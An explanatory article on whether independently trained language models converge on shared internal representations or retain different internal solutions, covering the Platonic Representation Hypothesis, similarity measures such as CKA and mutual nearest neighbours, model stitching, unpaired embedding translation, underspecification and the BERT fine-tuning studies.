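# Do large language models converge on one internal representation, or keep different internal solutions after training?

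## What it means for two models to be the same inside

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies and research groups train these models separately, on different text and from different random starting points, yet the trained models often answer a question in much the same way. They may or may not also be alike inside. An internal solution is the way a trained network computes its outputs, which includes both its internal activity and the steps that use that activity. Some researchers argue for convergence, meaning that separately trained models become more alike internally. Others argue for multiplicity, meaning that several different internal solutions do equally well on the training task and each training run arrives at one of them.

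Researchers studied this question in image-recognition networks before large language models existed. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four such networks that differed only in their random initial weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Many units in one network had a close counterpart in another, but some had none.

### How a language model works

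An LLM first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, applying a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplying by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which carries information from the first layer to the last. A final matrix turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high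 probability. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an input. "Representation" means both the vector of these activations for one input and the arrangement of such vectors over many inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of the word "dog", whose vector lies fairly close to the vectors for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

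The weights start as random numbers. Pretraining adjusts them over a very large body of text so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next. This whole process is called a pretraining run, and it produces a base model. Fine-tuning, or post-training, covers all later training: supervised training on example answers, preference optimisation (which makes preferred answers more probable) and reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions). A commercial chatbot is a fine-tuned model. Two chatbots may therefore resemble each other because their base models were similar, because their fine-tuning was similar, or both.

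### Five levels of sameness

Researchers who report convergence do not always mean the same thing by it. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, call the notion underspecified and ask what exactly converges. Two models can match at five levels:

- weights: the same learned numbers stand in the same places
- representations: both models arrange the same inputs in the same way, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other
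- features: both models register the same properties of the input, for instance that a sentence is in French; a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and not to a single unit
- computation: both models get from input to output by the same steps
- outputs: both models give the same probabilities to the next token

Two models with the same architecture and identical weights match at every level. Similar outputs are much weaker evidence that two models are the same inside. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that two networks with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations. The outputs may also be similar only because the inputs tested were easy, and unfamiliar inputs can bring out differences. If the outputs differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the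 final output layer accounts for the whole difference.

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. The networks place the numbers around a circle. Some then use the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers, while others use the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two points and gets the answer from its position. Changes in the networks' width and in the strength of their attention produced sharp switches between the two methods.

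Even here, whether two models count as the same depends on how finely one describes the steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reanalyses Clock and Pizza networks and finds that both use the same scheme. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network combines the groups to single one out. The networks differ neuron by neuron but carry out the same algorithm under this more abstract description. Anyone claiming that two models share a computation therefore has to specify how detailed the description is, as well as its level.

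Networks can also compute the same function with different internal representations in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step. It analyzes a common similarity test, which measures how well a linear formula predicts one network's hidden activations from another's. The score depended mainly on the type of internal solution, especially whether the hidden layer was specific to the task, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Two networks that did the same job could therefore get a low score. Because these are toy networks, the finding shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in LLMs.

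*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity more strictly, as similarity on the especially demanding task of reconstructing the entire input. Two representations that are similar in this sense are also similar for every task whose answer is a fixed function of the input. Models trained on a narrower task need to preserve only what that task requires, so they can differ in the irrelevant details they discard.

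### Differences that do not count

Some differences in the weights make no difference to what a network does. The simplest is a reordering of the hidden units. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) writes a two-layer network as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear function. Take two hidden units, and let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Unit A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 4. Unit B has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight −1. For the input (3, 1):

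- unit A gives 3 − 1 = 2, and unit B gives 3 + 2 = 5
- the output is 4 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 3

If we put unit B first and swap the outgoing weights to match, the hidden activations become (5, 2) instead of (2, 5), and the output is still −1 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 3. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because σ acts on each unit separately and the sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping only the incoming weights would change the output to 4 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 18. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged.

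Rotating the residual stream also leaves a model's output unchanged, provided the weights are changed to compensate. Let x be a vector in the stream and Q an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles and satisfies QᵀQ = I. When x is replaced by Qx, every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ, which gives the same result because WQᵀQx = Wx. Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, so that its output is in the rotated coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this argument for a single block. For a whole model, *ARO* (2026) adds the condition that the same rotation must be applied to the token vectors, all the layers and the output matrix, because they share one stream.

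The normalisation step between blocks must also be compatible with rotation. In many models this step is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotation does not change the length, though any learned rescaling in the step must first be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices. An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction in the space, so a model that uses it must be rewritten in an equivalent form before it can be rotated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model and its rotated copy give identical outputs for any input sequence.

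Attention weights can also be changed in ways that leave the model's function intact. Attention computes how much one position draws on another by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, show for the original transformer design that rotating both vectors together leaves the product unchanged, and they use this to bring two models' weights closer together before merging them. An arbitrary rotation inside a feed-forward network would change its function, because the nonlinear step acts on each unit separately. Only reordering the units and, for ReLU, rescaling them would preserve it. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that whole attention heads, the parallel units of attention within a layer, can be reordered. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tabulates these symmetries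 and some smaller ones, and notes that others exist only for particular values of the weights, but nobody claims to have a full list.

### What can differ, and where the variety lies

Two models may be trained from different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Even runs with the same seed can differ, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Computers round the results of additions, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these small differences can grow over many training steps. Models can also differ in training data, architecture, size and objective (the quantity that training improves).

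The conclusions researchers can draw from a comparison depend on which of these factors they held fixed. Two runs that differ only in seed isolate the effect of chance. Two companies' chatbots usually differ in nearly everything, so a difference between them has no single obvious cause. Holding the training data fixed makes similarities harder to interpret, though, since the models may agree because they picked up the same quirks of that data. Quanta Magazine therefore describes agreement between models trained on different data as more compelling evidence that they have captured something about the world.

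Variety between models also differs from variety inside one model. Suppose one model always answers "yes" to a question, another always answers "no", and a third gives each answer half the time. The 
pooled answers from the first two look just like the answers from the third, but only the first two models disagree with each other. Output diversity is how much a single model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. A single network can also contain several mechanisms for the same task. In the clock-arithmetic experiments, networks often ran multiple imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

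### Two scores for comparing representations

Researchers cannot directly compare activation vectors from two models, because the units have no common order and the layers may have different widths. Instead, they feed the same inputs to both models and check whether the representations of those inputs relate to one another in the same way in each model.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Let X and Y be the two models' representations of the same n inputs, and let N(X, i) be the set of the k inputs closest to input i in X. Then

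mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N(X, i) ∩ N(Y, i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the members that the two sets share. The score runs from 0 to 1. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that models are converging on one representation, used k = 10 and about 1,000 inputs.

In a toy calculation with five animal words and k = 2, each model represents a word by a single number instead of thousands.

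| Word | Model X | Model Y | Nearest two in X | Nearest two in Y | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 8 | cat, wolf | wolf, jellyfish | 0.5 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | 3 | 10 | cat, dog | dog, jellyfish | 0.5 |
| jellyfish | 8 | 14 | squid, wolf | squid, wolf | 1 |
| squid | 9 | 17 | jellyfish, wolf | jellyfish, wolf | 1 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, but neighbours picked at random would agree half the time, because each word has only four possible neighbours. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, chance agreement is about 0.01.

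Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. For each model one computes a matrix of similarities between every pair of inputs, usually the inner products of their vectors, and centres it by removing the averages. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices when one treats each as a single long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. In the notation of Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who introduced it for comparing neural networks,

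CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where K and L are the two similarity matrices and HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)². Here H is the matrix that does the centring, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

CKA stays the same if a representation is rotated, its units are reordered or all its activations are multiplied by the same number. It can change under other invertible linear maps, which may stretch some directions more than others. Some earlier measures were unaffected by such stretching too, because the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues argued that stretching matters to how networks learn. They also proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map gives every pair of full-rank representations the same score once the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs. This situation is common for LLMs, for example when layers have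 several thousand units and the test uses 1,000 inputs.

For the five animal words, CKA is 0.71. If "cat" moves from 0 to −100 in model Y, every word keeps the same two nearest neighbours and mKNN stays at 0.8, but CKA falls to 0.25. This is because mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. Huh and colleagues preferred mKNN partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical to whether two models represent the world alike.

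## The view that models converge on one representation

The best-known form of the convergence view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that the representations of neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the world that produced them corresponds to the objects.

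The hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others:

- separately trained models represent the same inputs in similar ways
- this similarity grows as models become larger and more capable
- the representation they approach is a statistical model of the world, meaning of how likely events are to occur, alone and together

The first claim is older than the hypothesis. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak contrasted two extremes. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The "snowflakes" scenario is that networks have very different internals that are incompatible with one another. Huh and colleagues argue for the Anna Karenina scenario and add that the shared representation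 reflects the world. This addition could be false even if models do become more alike, for instance if they merely share the quirks of their training data.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues first argue that fewer representations are possible as the number of tasks grows. A representation that works for two tasks must work for each of them, so adding a task can only shrink the choice. A model that only has to tell dogs from cars can rely on fur, wheels or outline. If it must also identify the breed and say what the dog is doing, most of those shortcuts no longer suffice. Predicting the next token of varied text amounts to many tasks at once, because the right continuation may depend on grammar, facts or arithmetic. Models trained on more text should therefore have fewer representations open to them. The argument doesn't establish that they converge on a single one,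 since several quite different representations could remain however many tasks are added.

Their second argument is that larger networks are more likely to converge because they can express more functions. Suppose that one representation is the best possible for the training objective. Small networks may be unable to express it, so two small networks of different design learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, in which case both can learn it. The argument assumes that there is a single best representation, that training finds it, and that different objectives have nearly the same optimum.

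Size also creates a problem for the hypothesis, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues respond with a third argument, that training favours simple solutions. Some training methods do so explicitly, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Deep networks also tend towards simple fits without such penalties, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency strengthens with size. The argument from size depends on this supposition, because larger networks might otherwise become more varied. It also requires that the same solutions be simple for networks of different designs.

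### An idealised world in which models must agree

Huh and colleagues describe an imaginary world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each way of observing it, such as photographs or words, gives every event exactly one observation and never gives two events the same one. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing events a and b as a pair from within a short time window, and let P(a) be the overall probability of a. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events is

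PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

It is positive if the events occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often.

A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are observations from the same time window, and negative pairs are observations drawn independently. The model assigns a vector f(a) to each observation, and the inner product of two vectors serves as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. The derivation then has four steps:

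1. If a share p of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the true odds as [p × P(a, b)] / [(1 − p) × P(a) × P(b)].
2. The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a, b) + c, where c = log [p / (1 − p)] is the same for every pair.
3. A perfectly trained model therefore satisfies f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.
4. Because photographs and words both correspond one to one with events, they occur together with the same probabilities. A model trained only on photographs and another trained only on words end up with the same matrix of similarities, apart from the constant.

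Suppose every hour is either rainy or sunny, each half the time, and neighbouring hours tend to have the same weather.

| Pair of neighbouring hours | Actual probability | Probability if independent | PMI | PMI + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| sun, sun | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| rain, sun | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| sun, rain | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

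The last column assumes five positive pairs for every four negative ones, so c = log(5/4) = 0.22. One number per event, 0.83 for rain and −0.83 for sun, is enough to produce these inner products, because 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69. The model trained on photographs might give rain 0.83 while the model trained on words gives it −0.83. The similarities would still be the same in both models, so CKA between them would be 1.

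The proof assumes that events are discrete, observations lose no information, data are plentiful, and training finds the optimum. It also assumes that the probabilities satisfy a smoothness condition, which guarantees that vectors with the required inner products exist. Real photographs and captions do not correspond one to one, so they violate the assumption that observations lose no information. The proof also does not directly cover LLMs, which learn to predict tokens rather than classify pairs. Other results, known as identifiability theorems, deal with predictive models. Huh and colleagues present the PMI matrix as one candidate for the shared representation and acknowledge that different assumptions would lead to different candidates.

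They tested the idea on colours. From small photographs, they counted which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other, computed the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI were close together. They then made similar arrangements of 20 colour words using embeddings from two text models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words. All three arrangements roughly resembled the way people perceive colours. The resemblance in the second text model suggests that the result may extend beyond contrastive learning, although 20 words are a very small test.

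### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2024 on models that are now old. They first compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places and the mKNN score. They also counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, meaning it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another more than models that solved few. But 60 of the 78 were contrastive networks from one design family (ResNet), many of them trained on synthetic images. The weaker models may therefore have differed partly because their training images did.

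The second experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models processed the images, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families processed the captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest mKNN score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the images, and the relationship was roughly linear. The resemblance was greatest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, and decreased when CLIP was fine-tuned to classify images.

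The scores reached only 0.16, which means that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above the chance level of about 0.01 for a single comparison, but keeping the highest score from many pairs of layers also raises the score unrelated models would get. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

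In a wider set of language models, those with representations more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also scored better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Huh and colleagues expected this if models are approaching a more accurate picture of the world, but larger models may simply score higher on both the similarity measure and the tests.

The trend also depends on how similarity is measured. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality, and the trend became clearer as they looked at smaller neighbourhoods. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds convergence only in local neighbourhoods after correcting for chance, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction can itself remove a global trend.

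### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freeze both, and train a simple layer s to connect them. If L is the error on test data and the join comes after layer ℓ, then

stitching penalty = minimum over s of L(A above ℓ ∘ s ∘ B up to ℓ) − L(A)

where ∘ means that one part feeds into the next, from right to left. If network A makes 5% errors on its own and the stitched network makes 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The connecting layer has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn the task itself.

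Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. Stitching the two together lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points at every layer they tried. When lower layers from networks trained without labels replaced those of networks trained with labels, accuracy fell by up to 5 points. Stitching in an untrained network lowered accuracy much more, particularly at later layers, so the connecting layer alone does not explain the small losses between trained networks. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, which fits the claim that better models learn better versions of the same representation.

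Stitching and CKA can disagree. For one pair of networks, one trained with labels and the other without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, although the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues explain how this can happen with a thought experiment. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector lowers CKA, but the connecting layer can ignore them. A low penalty therefore shows that B's representation contains what A needs in an easily usable form, but not that the two representations are the same, because B's may also contain much else.

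All of these experiments used image models. For language models, Huh and colleagues cite work that connected a vision model to an LLM with only a single linear layer. The combined model could caption images and answer questions about them.

### Translating between models without paired examples

Similarity scores and stitching both require researchers to know which activations come from the same input. If two representations have the same shape, it should be possible to align them without this knowledge, as one can align two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) with text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, mainly for search. Their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers only models with the same objective and modality, but is stronger because it requires that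 a translation between their representations can be learned without any matched pairs.

Their method, vec2vec, starts from the embeddings of one million passages in one model and of a million different passages in the other. Small networks convert each model's vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space. Training pursues four goals:

- other networks, called discriminators, should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones
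- a vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged
- a vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged
- translation should preserve the inner products between vectors

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues embedded new passages with both models and counted how often a translated vector was closer to the correct passage's vector than to any other candidate's. They used 8,192 candidates for Wikipedia passages and medical records, and 800 for tweets. They had trained the translators only on questions and Wikipedia text.

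| Translation | Wikipedia, no translation | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 80% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows matter most. GTE and Stella are both built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors match even without translation. The 1% results on medical records are still above chance, but they show that a translation learned on one kind of text may largely fail on another.

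Jha and colleagues also report cosine similarities of up to 0.92 between translated and correct vectors, but a high similarity does not always mean that the vectors are matched correctly. In translations from Granite to GTE, a simpler baseline reached a similarity of 0.85 but got almost no matches right, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and got 95% right.

The method was unstable across random seeds. In a test with 15 seeds, only three runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy, and Jha and colleagues selected the best of several initialisations for their main results. The method also worked less well with CLIP, whose training included images. Accuracy was 0% to 35% when translating into CLIP's space and 0% to 72% when translating out of it. Most of the models had only 109 to 278 million parameters, although translation to and from a model with 4 billion parameters found the correct match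 among 1,024 candidates about 90% of the time.

Someone who steals a database of embeddings can learn about the underlying texts by translating the embeddings, without access to the model that made them. In a test on 50 emails, an LLM judge found that reconstructions from translated vectors revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails for some pairs of models.

A simpler method gives better evidence that the shapes match. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the trained networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation. A rotation cannot bend one representation into the shape of another, as a flexible network might. The procedure sorts each model's vectors into clusters, then pairs clusters across models by matching the patterns of similarity among them. It fits a rotation to these rough pairs and refines it step by step. The method runs on an ordinary processor and needs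 about 60,000 samples, while vec2vec uses two million.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, compared vec2vec and mini-vec2vec with a related method of their own, GeoWarP, on ten pairs of text-embedding models. They measured the average share of wrong candidates that lie closer than the right one, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for a random one. Vec2vec scored 0.41, not far from chance, while mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003 and GeoWarP 0.0000. Vec2vec's failures therefore seem to come from its unstable training rather than from a lack of shared structure in the text models.

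Schnaus and colleagues, who include Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's original proponents, applied GeoWarP to images and text. Across 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, the score averaged 0.154, so among 1,000 captions about 150 wrong ones would be closer to an image than the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006. The unpaired translation still captured broad categories. It put 47.4% of the images in a standard ten-class test in the correct class, compared with 10% for guessing. It also worked when the images and captions came from different datasets, though somewhat less well (0.236), so it did not depend on hidden pairs in the data.

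Translation succeeded more often where CKA was higher. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in success. But computing CKA requires matched examples, so no one can yet reliably predict from unpaired data alone whether a translation will work. The captions were also relatively careful descriptions of images, and Schnaus and colleagues note that much text on the web does not describe anything visible.

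### What proponents concede

Models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, that two models can become only as similar as the information shared by their data and the capacity of each model allow. To support this, they used an LLM to shorten detailed image captions to various lengths and found that language and vision models were more similar when the captions were more detailed.

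"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also limits its claim to systems that perform many tasks. A model that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may share little, and a narrow task may reward shortcuts unrelated to the wider world. The paper reports that robotics had not yet shown the same level of convergence. Some of the similarity between models may also come from the people who build them, since researchers prefer systems that resemble human thinking and designs that suit the available hardware.

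Researchers who accept that models grow more alike disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what that is. The word "overwhelming" is hard to reconcile with the disputes over how to measure convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests, more modestly, that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data.

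## The view that training leaves many different solutions

The opposing view is that many internal solutions can fit the same training task, and that chance helps determine which one a network learns. If so, two models can have the same test score and still differ in ways the score does not measure.

Trained networks can differ in two ways. Some give the same answers on inputs like those in their training data but different answers on unfamiliar inputs, because they have learned different rules. Others give the same answers to every possible input and differ only in how they compute them. Researchers can expose different rules with well-chosen test questions, but they have to look inside the networks to find different computations behind identical answers.

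### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) set out an influential version of this view in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data. The pipeline includes the network's design, its data, the training procedure and the final test.

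Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they remain infectious. At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D themselves. The later course of the epidemic depends on their individual values.

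| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate, β − 1/D | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.20 | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.20 | 48% |

The last column follows from the formula 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β × D. Nobody could use the early counts to tell the two diseases apart. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of D, a choice as arbitrary as a random seed.

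Statisticians knew the problem long before deep learning. Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose an analyst wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and several choices may predict almost equally well while suggesting different explanations of the outcome. Later researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

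Rashomon set = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest possible error + ε}

Training can be predictable even when the Rashomon set is large, because it might always arrive at the same member of the set, for instance the simplest one, as Huh and colleagues suppose. Underspecification concerns the models that a pipeline actually returns, so researchers can test for it by running the same pipeline several times with different seeds.

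D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. For example, one image classifier learned to rely on the surgical ink that doctors sometimes use to mark suspicious skin lesions. When a shortcut like this works on the training data, every model trained on that data should learn it, whereas identically trained models from an underspecified pipeline should fail in different ways.

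They found such variation in image classifiers. Across fifty copies of one network trained with different seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs that showed objects in unusual settings. For a larger network with much more pretraining, two copies disagreed on 6% and 25%. Scale may have reduced the disagreement, but all 30 copies of the larger network started from the same pretrained weights, which would also make them more alike.

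For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained a 340-million-parameter version five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed much more in how they associated gender with professions. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model could therefore perform well without a strong gender association.

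The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed. On a related task, in which models work out whom a pronoun refers to, those fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations. Five runs are too few to estimate the usual size of this effect, but they suggest that some properties of a model depend on the random seed even when the training objective is broad.

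There is also a mathematical reason to expect underspecification. A network with more adjustable weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. Networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs can triple one network's error and barely affect another's. This argument does not apply directly to LLMs, because they usually have more training tokens than weights.

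### One hundred fine-tunings of the same model

The best-known early demonstration in language models is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

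The models behaved very similarly on new MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a diagnostic set on which shallow rules fail. One such rule is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This rule works well on MNLI, but it doesn't account for who did what to whom.

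| Type of example | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

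Some models almost always applied the word-overlap rule to swapped sentences, while others often correctly classified them as having a different meaning. All 100 models, however, failed almost completely on passives. Even the best models scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing on most of these examples, so none had fully learned the grammar.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training loss has many low points that are equally easy to reach. Which one a run reaches would depend on its initial weights and the order of its examples. As remedies, they proposed models with a stronger built-in preference for certain solutions and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. Both would reduce the number of possible solutions, which is also how Huh and colleagues expect models to converge.

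### Separate regions of weight space

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined whether these differences in behaviour correspond to differences in the weights. They used the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. Their method mixes the weights of two models in varying proportions and measures how well each mixture does. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' weights, L is the loss on the task and α is the share of the first model, then

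barrier = maximum over α of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Suppose both models have a loss of 0.5. If an equal mixture also has a loss of 0.5, and no other mixture has a higher loss, there is no barrier and the models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If the equal mixture has a loss of 0.8, there is a barrier of at least 0.3 between them.

Barriers were low between models that did well on the word-overlap examples in HANS, and also between models that did badly, but they were higher between the two groups. Juneja and colleagues then sorted the models into two clusters by a measure based on these barriers, using only ordinary MNLI examples. A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on HANS. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. *Understanding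 the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin.

The same pattern appeared when BERT learned to recognise whether two questions have the same meaning. Longer training on this task did not make the models converge. Some models near the boundary between clusters moved to the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The rule a model ends up with may therefore be predictable early in training.

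Two networks that work the same way can still have a barrier between them if their hidden units are in different orders. In image classification, researchers have often found that barriers largely vanish once they match up the units. Juneja and colleagues applied one of these matching methods and found that the units were already aligned. They conclude that the basins are probably distinct, though a better matching they missed could still connect them.

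The basins also do not separate two rules perfectly. Models near the boundary between the clusters behaved in intermediate ways, and the clusters differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy as well as on HANS. On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, models outside the main group were extremely rare.

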